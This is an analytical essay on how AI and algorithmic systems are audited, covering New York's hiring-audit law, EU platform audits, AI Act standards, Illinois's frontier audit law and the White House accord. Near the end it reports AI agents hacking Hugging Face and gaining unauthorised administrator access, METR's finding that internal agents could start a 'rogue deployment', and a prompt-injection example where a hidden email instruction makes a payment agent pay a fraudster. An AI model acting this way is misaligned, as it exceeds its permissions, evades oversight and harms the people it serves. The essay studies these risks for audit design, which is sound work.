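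In the audits that disclosed enough for this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the missing applicants probably did not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still large. Auditors had to report how many applicants were missing from the calculation, but the law set no threshold above which an audit became worthless.

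### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under the law. Most auditors approved of its aims but said they had to make up much of the job themselves. One said that the city's guidance barely covers sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data "that would give stellar results". Another had a client that lacked data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly evenly split. The rules forbid guessing demographic data, but auditors said the practice continued.

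The law placed duties only on employers, but software vendors often held the records. Auditors had to persuade vendors to hand over data, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers made this harder. Auditors also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some advised the clients they audited, while others thought that anyone who gave advice could not be an auditor. A few early audits were done by another department of the same employer, on the reasoning that a separate department was independent.

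### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators sent 75 per cent of the calls to the wrong place.

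The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs many of these audits and gains business when employers expect stricter enforcement.

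All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so employers that had posted nothing were less likely to be checked. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no such power.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer review of published audits and more use of the city's own technical experts. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because null compliance means that such evidence would be hard to see even if most covered employers were ignoring the law.

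The department may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as more staff, a larger budget and a new research division. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement in general and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

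### Audits of the largest online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether companies meet duties such as handling reports of illegal content and assessing "systemic risks", for example to children or elections. Many of these risks involve recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

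This law requires much more than New York's. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how to perform the audits, requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. The auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and then give an overall opinion on the same scale. A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative.

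The duties themselves are loosely worded. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Under the Commission's approach, each platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first audit reports, which 19 platforms and search engines published at the end of 2024, and found that auditors relied heavily on the companies' own definitions of unclear terms in the law. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY used the text of the law as the criterion and added "management's definition" of the unclear word where one existed. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta defined a timely decision on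 a complaint as one made within 72 hours, and "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user in the affected country for 24 hours. Holznagel found no place where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

Holznagel blames the auditors. He argues that the Act requires them to assess compliance with the law, and that an auditor who adopts the company's reading of the law is assessing compliance with the company's wishes instead. He thinks the Commission's reference to benchmarks can only mean using compatible metrics. But this is hard to reconcile with the regulation's preamble, which says that if a platform meets its own benchmark and the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Under that guidance, an auditor who thought 72 hours too slow would still have to pass the platform. The preamble isn't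 binding by itself, and the Act outranks the regulation, so Holznagel may be right about the law, but the Commission had pointed the auditors towards the practice he criticises.

The result of an audit could depend on which criterion the auditor chose. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting, so users had to choose it repeatedly. Meta complied if the law requires only that the option exists, but probably did not if users must be able to make an effective choice. EY never said which reading it was applying, and it did not mention the problem in its report.

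### Where the platforms' auditors declined to conclude

EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and the accounting firm KPMG reached no conclusion on six in its audit of TikTok. In both audits, these provisions included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect minors. The European Commission was already investigating the platforms over such duties. EY said it could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion because the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence.

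Holznagel calls these gaps illegitimate because nothing in the Act lets auditors skip a duty because a regulator is looking at it. The Act does anticipate some gaps, and its text, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires auditors who cannot audit certain elements to explain why. EY's explanation was poor, since EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, and in any audit someone else might learn more later. As a result, readers got no conclusion on the duties that most worried the regulator.

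FTI Consulting, which audited X, showed that an auditor could do otherwise. Although the Commission had opened proceedings against X over the same risk duties, FTI audited X's compliance with them and reported that it had seen no evidence of "robust and effective" risk assessments. FTI also made some vague requirements measurable. It judged whether X's terms and conditions were in clear and plain language by running readability tests, and it disclosed the benchmark.

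X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets this as a way to avoid FTI's recommendations. This alone doesn't prove X's motive, since companies change auditors for many reasons. But the Act lets each platform choose its auditor, and other audit firms will have noticed that X replaced the most critical one.

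Auditors were especially cautious about algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY said it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. KPMG's and Deloitte's reports contained similar statements. EY did compare the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender with what YouTube tells the public about the recommender's main parameters. That comparison could reveal a false description, but not whether the recommender promotes harmful videos to teenagers. Holznagel found little sign that auditors had tested the platforms on a large scale, for instance by submitting many reports of illegal content and seeing what happened.

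### Negative opinions that say little

Even with auditors this cautious, 18 of the 19 platforms received negative opinions in the first round, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received "positive with comments", and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion.

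These results are less severe than they look, because a single failed duty makes the overall opinion "negative". A platform that missed one reporting requirement gets the same label as one that broke a dozen rules. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall opinion about which platform is safer, and the useful information is in the conclusions on each duty.

Audit conclusions under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined audit reports on eight platforms and found significant variation in how they documented compliance with one narrow duty, to let influencers declare when a post is advertising. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) found significant problems in how auditors of 19 platforms and search engines had verified compliance with transparency duties. Two platforms may therefore get different results for the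 same conduct because their auditors worked differently.

Unlike New York's audits, these produced a public record of how companies interpreted the law. Before 2024, outsiders did not know that Facebook took "timely" to mean 72 hours. Regulators and campaigners can now argue that it should mean 24 hours, and the Commission can specify a number of hours in its guidance.

### The AI Act's missing standards

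The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and others because they are safety components of products such as lifts. Here too the law uses general terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", accuracy must be "appropriate", and any remaining risk must be "acceptable".

Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a finished standard, the law presumes that a developer who follows the standard meets the matching duty. Developers may ignore the standards, but then they must make their own case that, say, 92 per cent accuracy is appropriate for a tool that screens nurses.

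The EU AI Act requires no independent audit for most high-risk uses, including hiring, because developers assess their own systems. Developers of some biometric systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must use an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Without those standards, more systems would go to outside assessors, who would have no agreed criteria to apply.

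In May 2023, before the Act was law, the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by 30 April 2025. Legislators agreed on the text only in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, so the drafting committees began work on requirements that were still changing. They could not simply adopt an international management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, because the Act is about what a product may do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have much more experience writing standards for brakes and boilers than turning a right to non-discrimination into a test. The committees also work by consensus, which is slow. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025.

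The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have started the duties once standards were available, or on set final dates if they never were. Legislators preferred fixed start dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

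### Was it right to wait?

The platform audits provide the best argument for the delay. When the law took effect without criteria, the companies being audited chose their own. Thousands of AI developers would have had to do the same in August 2026, many with far smaller legal departments than Meta's. Some would have spent heavily on a reading of "appropriate" that a later standard contradicted. Early choices are also hard to undo, since a company that has passed two audits with a 72-hour benchmark will resist a change to 24 hours.

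However, the delay leaves people without protection from hiring tools and other high-risk uses for another 16 months, and from AI in products for another 12. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly. A later start therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Companies that prepared on time also gain nothing from doing so, and may reasonably expect the next deadline to move too.

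Waiting for clear criteria before requiring audits also means losing the chance to learn from early ones. Nobody knew how auditors would calculate an impact ratio until they had produced more than a hundred audits, over half of which contained impossible values. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the others. The comparison is somewhat generous to the city, because a first attempt improves later ones only if someone examines it, and in New York university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union did most of the examining.

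The EU had options between full enforcement and delay. The AI Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards arrive late. Legislators could also have kept the original date for duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping records, and required developers to publish the benchmarks they were using in the meantime. Evidence from the platform audits favors that approach over waiting, because published benchmarks gave regulators something specific to dispute. Fixed dates put pressure on the drafting committees, but they also mean the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

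### Missing criteria or weak enforcement?

Some of New York's failures came from weak enforcement. Under the existing rules, the city could have routed complaints properly and rejected reports with ratios above 1. It could also have asked employers that had posted nothing how they weighted their tools' scores, and demanded any audits they were holding back. But even a diligent regulator could not have used Local Law 144 to act against a tool with a ratio of 0.5, reject an audit because most applicants' race was unknown, or cover an employer that gave the interview slightly more weight than the score. The law would have needed a pass mark, a limit on missing data and a wider definition of the tools it covered.

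Missing criteria also explain why the platforms' auditors accepted the companies' definitions, and the Commission made this worse by telling auditors to start from those definitions. Missing criteria do not explain why other firms skipped the risk duties. FTI audited those duties under the same law while an investigation was open, so the other firms could have done so too, and the Commission could have objected when they did not. X was free to change auditors because the Act lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, which clearer criteria would not alter.

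The AI Act was delayed only because criteria were missing, since no regulator yet had any high-risk duties to enforce. Better criteria would also make enforcement easier. If New York's law covered every tool that scores applicants, however much weight the employer gave the score, an employer that used one without posting an audit would clearly be breaking the law, and the department could no longer cite a lack of evidence.

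## What can auditors measure against when there is no agreed standard?

No law or technical standard yet sets how safe a frontier model has to be. Auditors of these models, or of the companies that build them, therefore measure against other criteria, which the developer usually wrote. What a favourable result proves depends on which criteria the auditor used.

### Illinois and the developer's own framework

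Many leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, makes these frameworks the basis of a compulsory audit. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

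The audit duty falls on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had trained the world's most capable model but had revenues of only $400 million would have to publish some basic facts about the model but would not need an audit.

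From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. But each developer sets its own thresholds, tests and safeguards.

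The annual audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework, and describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation.

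The statute limits the audit to the requirements of Section 10, which deals with frameworks and public reports, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The duty to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15. An auditor could therefore find substantial compliance at a company that had concealed an incident from the state, unless the company had also promised in its framework to report such incidents.

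### A vague promise and a testable one

Auditing a company against its own framework is circular, because a company that promises less has less to fail. Suppose two developers each ask expert testers to try to get help from a new model with making a nerve agent. In both cases the testers succeed in 3 of 200 attempts with the safeguards switched on, and both developers release their models anyway. Their frameworks contain different promises:

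- Developer A: "We will release a model only when appropriate safeguards are in place."
- Developer B: "We will not release a model if expert testers obtain usable help with a nerve agent in more than 1 of 200 attempts."

Developer B's auditor must report a deviation, and the company may have to pay a penalty. Developer A's auditor has nothing to compare the 3 successes with. If the managers believe their safeguards were appropriate, the auditor will find it hard to contradict them, and developer A passes. The models are equally dangerous, but the company with the stricter policy gets the worse report. The Act allows developer B to replace the 1 with a 5 next year, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

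The Act gives auditors some protection against empty promises. A framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, so an auditor could report that developer A's framework describes none. But the Act does not specify how much detail is enough. An auditor who follows ISAE 3000, which rules out vague criteria, could also refuse the work until developer A made its promise more specific. The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor, but it does not require any auditor to accept the work. Refusing works only if most auditors do it, and the accounting firms that audited the large online platforms mostly adopted their clients' definitions instead.

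A favourable Illinois report will still be useful evidence that a company did roughly what it had publicly said it would do, which outsiders cannot now check. The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part, because auditors know how to find out whether a safety team can stop a release, regardless of what the company promised in its framework. But readers will have to study the framework itself to judge whether those promises were adequate.

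### Auditing standards that nobody has written

The Act also requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, told legislators that developers could not comply because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits.

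NetChoice is right that there is no agreed standard, but it overstates the consequences. General standards such as ISAE 3000 already cover how to gather evidence, test controls and word a conclusion, and an auditor can apply them to a safety framework. They do not explain how to judge whether a company's testers were skilled enough, or whether they tried hard enough to make the model misbehave, so two auditors could follow the same standards and disagree about that. A court might eventually have to decide whether an audit that followed only these general standards met the Act's requirements.

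Developers have almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits. A standards board of the kind Manheim and colleagues propose could use that time to write the missing methods. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers commission a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial audit would also show auditors which promises they cannot test.

### California relies on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came first and served as a model for Illinois. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the Illinois law, and it also requires large developers to publish a framework. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires an independent audit, so readers of a framework published under SB 53 have no auditor's conclusion to rely on when judging whether it is accurate.

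In a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Singer and colleagues defend leaving risk practices to the companies, because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. But they conclude that California needs to strengthen the bodies and methods that verify what companies disclose. They also want the state to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California allows developers 15 days to report such an incident, compared with 72 hours in Illinois.

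The Carnegie report also lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California must make early. That choice could affect Illinois too, because developers will probably publish one framework for both states. If California insisted on specific thresholds, Illinois auditors would have more to measure against.

### Checking one claim at a time

An auditor can avoid the question of what is safe enough by verifying a single factual claim. Suppose a developer states that it used about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, which is below the Illinois threshold. Its records show 20,000 chips running for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and worked at 40 per cent of its capacity on average. The total is

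20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵.

If the records are genuine, the claim is true and a second auditor would reach the same answer, which is more assurance than most other kinds of AI audit can provide.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the claim. The Illinois threshold also counts computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If this later training took another 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply. The auditor would have correctly verified the claim about the first stage of training, but a reader who took it as proof that the developer was exempt would be wrong.

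### Certificates for companies and for products

Companies can also ask an outside body to certify them against a published standard. For ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier checks that a company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The company did not write the standard, but it still sets part of what it is measured against. It decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may leave out some of the listed controls if it gives reasons. A company that tolerates a great deal of risk can therefore be certified as long as it manages that risk in an orderly way.

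Product standards deal more directly with the AI system itself. Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the supplier protects its systems and its customers' data. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offers these examinations together with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Desai reports that the joint offering combines the accountant's work with quarterly technical tests of the agent.

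A customer who sees both results knows that the supplier's controls met the accountants' criteria and that the agent recently passed a set of tests. This is much better evidence about a product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because somebody has tested the product. But it is weak evidence about the underlying model, which may behave differently in another company's agent. The customer also does not know how the model's developer decides what is safe to release.

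### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and some AI researchers and developers want to adopt them.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows a lot about virology. Its main claim is that the release will not materially raise the chance of someone making a dangerous virus. It supports this with three smaller claims:

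- The model refuses to give dangerous help, even to skilled testers.
- The company detects and bans users who keep trying.
- Thieves cannot steal the weights and strip out the safeguards.

The developer attaches evidence to each claim, such as test results, records of banned accounts and a security review. An auditor checks this evidence, then asks whether the three claims together are enough to support the main one. If the developer also lets customers fine-tune the model, they may be able to train it to stop refusing. None of the three claims covers this, so the argument fails even though all the evidence is sound. An auditor who worked through a list of tests might miss this problem.

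Somebody still has to decide what "safe enough" means in a safety case. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes numerical targets for the risk of death, but frontier AI has no such targets, so the developer chooses the limit. The developer also wants to conclude that the system is safe, which can make the safety case worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the outset that the Nimrod was safe. It also found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had failed to check the work properly.

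When an auditor accepts a safety case, readers learn that an outsider examined the whole argument and found no serious gap. The value of that finding depends on how hard the auditor looked for gaps.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union has gone further than the American states in telling developers what their frameworks must contain. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Until harmonised standards exist for these duties, developers may show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

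Signatories must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developer A's promise of "appropriate safeguards" would not meet these requirements. Before release, signatories must also send the Commission something close to a safety case, which explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

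The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own tests. It makes an exception if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already met certain conditions. It makes another if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators (the Code's example is a public call lasting 20 business days) and found none. A developer that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

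If these evaluators report a reassuring result, then outsiders, as well as the developer, have failed to find a dangerous ability or a way past the safeguards. That is evidence about the model, which an Illinois auditor does not have to produce. But the evaluators do not judge whether the company keeps its other promises. The Commission's AI Office supervises that, and the developer still sets the boundaries between tiers.

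### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Outsiders can usually find out what the criteria are in these cases, even if the criteria are weak, but they cannot do so for the US government's framework for testing frontier models. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and his order lets developers submit a model to the government up to 30 days before its public release. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

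Officials presented the framework the next day to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor reported that it would probably resemble the tests the government was already running, and that companies outside the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government largely left open-source model developers out of the preview. This put them at a disadvantage to larger competitors, because they could hardly prepare for a review whose terms they had not read.

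In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates urged the president to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, and the government responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

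The White House has not made clear why it wants secrecy. National security may be part of the reason, since publishing test questions about nerve agents could help both terrorists and developers who wanted to train their models to pass the test. But this argument applies only to the questions. The government could keep them secret and still publish its criteria, namely which risks it tests for and what result would worry it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

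The tests may still be useful to the government, which has considerable power over developers even though the tests are described as voluntary. In June, according to Forlini, the government imposed export controls that in effect withdrew two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from sale until it and Anthropic had strengthened the models' security. A favourable result proves almost nothing to anyone else. If a developer announced that its model had been through the review, a customer could not tell which risks the government had tested for, whether there was a pass mark, or whether the model had reached it.

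### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that calls for outside assessment without defining it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

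webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent "auditor or evaluator", and a committee of the board that receives their reports. The outsider must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

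The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a monitor to catch half of its model's attempts to break into other computers, and the monitor catches half, the control is operating as intended. The Illinois audit also measures a developer against its own standard, but the developer must at least publish its framework and the auditor's conclusions. None of the accord's four layers requires publication. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also doesn't specify whether the outsider must reach a conclusion against criteria or may just run tests.

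On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists them:

| Step for each company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
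| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor has to establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting the work. An auditor who signs in December could make the agreement conditional on seeing the standards. The auditor could also help the company write them, but would then be checking their own work, a conflict that Desai warns about. There is no deadline for finishing the audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". That is a continuing task, and a much wider one than assessing whether controls work.

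The signatories present the accord's loose wording as necessary for agreement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies are fierce competitors and disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so a detailed text might have had fewer signatures or none. They also promised to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. The history of fixed tests supports their position. If the accord had named particular benchmarks in September, some might have been useless by the time an auditor arrived.

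Desai welcomes the accord but wants rules to fill the gap in its definitions. Assessors would have to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods, have other professionals review their work, and state in each report what they left out. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that such rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from competitors who undercut them. Both critics earn their living from audits. Desai also accepts that smaller developers must be able to afford the process, which is a reason not to copy the heaviest requirements from finance.

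The signatories' argument justifies leaving the tests open, but not omitting the rules that Desai asks for. Barring auditors from auditing controls they helped design and requiring them to publish the criteria would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. The accord may lack these rules because six competitors had to sign it, but the companies could still adopt them.

For now, a favourable report under the accord would show only that an auditor chosen by the developer believes the controls work as the developer wants. It would not meet Illinois's requirements either. The Illinois General Assembly allows a developer to comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if that document requires equivalent independent audits, and the accord is voluntary. The White House's list of commitments does not include publishing the internal standards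 due on 31 January, but the companies could make the reports much more informative by doing so, because outsiders could then see what the auditors were measuring against.

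## What should an AI audit cover?

Once an auditor and a developer have agreed on criteria, they still have to decide what to apply them to. The auditor can examine a model (the trained network), a system (the model plus its instructions, filters and tools), or a whole company, including models that only its own staff use. Testing a model might show that it can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and testing the system might show that a filter keeps that explanation from customers. Only examining the company would show whether a disgruntled engineer could switch the filter off.

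Most outside assessors have looked at models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found comparatively little work on how companies govern risk. They argue that auditors should treat the company as the most important thing to audit, because a finding about one part can be correct and still mislead people about the rest. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

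### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

An auditor may examine only the best-behaved of a developer's systems. Developers keep many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the hack. An auditor could have written an accurate, favourable report on ChatGPT that same week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models from inside AI companies and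 so stands to benefit from this argument, but the timing of the problem supports it.

Settings can also change after the test. Suppose auditors send a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests. The model answers 200, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of those answers, so 10 get through. The developer later loosens the filter because customers complain about refusals, and it blocks only 80 per cent. If auditors sent the same requests again, 40 dangerous answers would get through, even though the model has not changed. Adding tools, changing the instructions or changing how the system chooses which model to use can have similar effects.

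AI systems that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A company might use one agent to read customers' emails and another to make payments. The first cannot spend money, and the second obeys only instructions from inside the company, so each passes its own audit. Then a fraudster hides a payment instruction in an email. The first agent includes it in a summary, and the second treats the summary as an internal instruction and pays. Testing a model alone can also overstate the danger, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind good controls.

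Finally, a product can be secure while the model behind it is not. A developer may check every customer's identity, limit how many requests each can make and watch for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a server from which hundreds of employees could copy them. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

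They say such errors are not rare, but they give mechanisms and examples rather than a count of misleading audits. The mechanisms are plausible enough that anyone who wants to generalise from one system to a company should have to justify doing so.

### Looking at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to examine a company from three perspectives. The first covers models and systems, including those still in development and the security software that protects them. The second covers computing hardware, because a company's chips can reveal activity that is missing from its documents. If a developer has 100,000 chips but can explain what only 80,000 of them are doing, it may be training a model it has not mentioned or may simply keep poor records, and an auditor would want to know about either. The third covers governance: who can stop a release, how the company responds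 to incidents, and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. Governance also affects how far the auditor can trust everything else, since a safety report is less reliable if its writer's bonus depends on the launch date.

The auditor must also decide which harms to look for. The same paper proposes four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model to plan cyberattacks.
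- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Failures of information security, such as theft of model weights or customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, or a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. The test is weak because the database contains only incidents that became public, and companies rarely announce thefts of their own secrets. The paper deliberately leaves out slower changes that no single company causes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

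Existing rules cover the four categories unevenly. California's and New York's frontier laws cover information security fully and misuse and unintended behaviour partly. They omit emergent social phenomena, which developers' own policies and the EU's code cover in part. An auditor who assessed a company only against the two state laws would therefore have no reason to check whether its chatbot was making lonely teenagers worse off.

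METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has already tried something close to a company-level examination. It studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. This conclusion depended partly on each company's safeguards, so METR could not have reached it by testing a public chatbot. But METR examined only one kind of risk, and a favourable result would not have shown whether criminals could misuse the same companies' products.

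### The case for narrow audits

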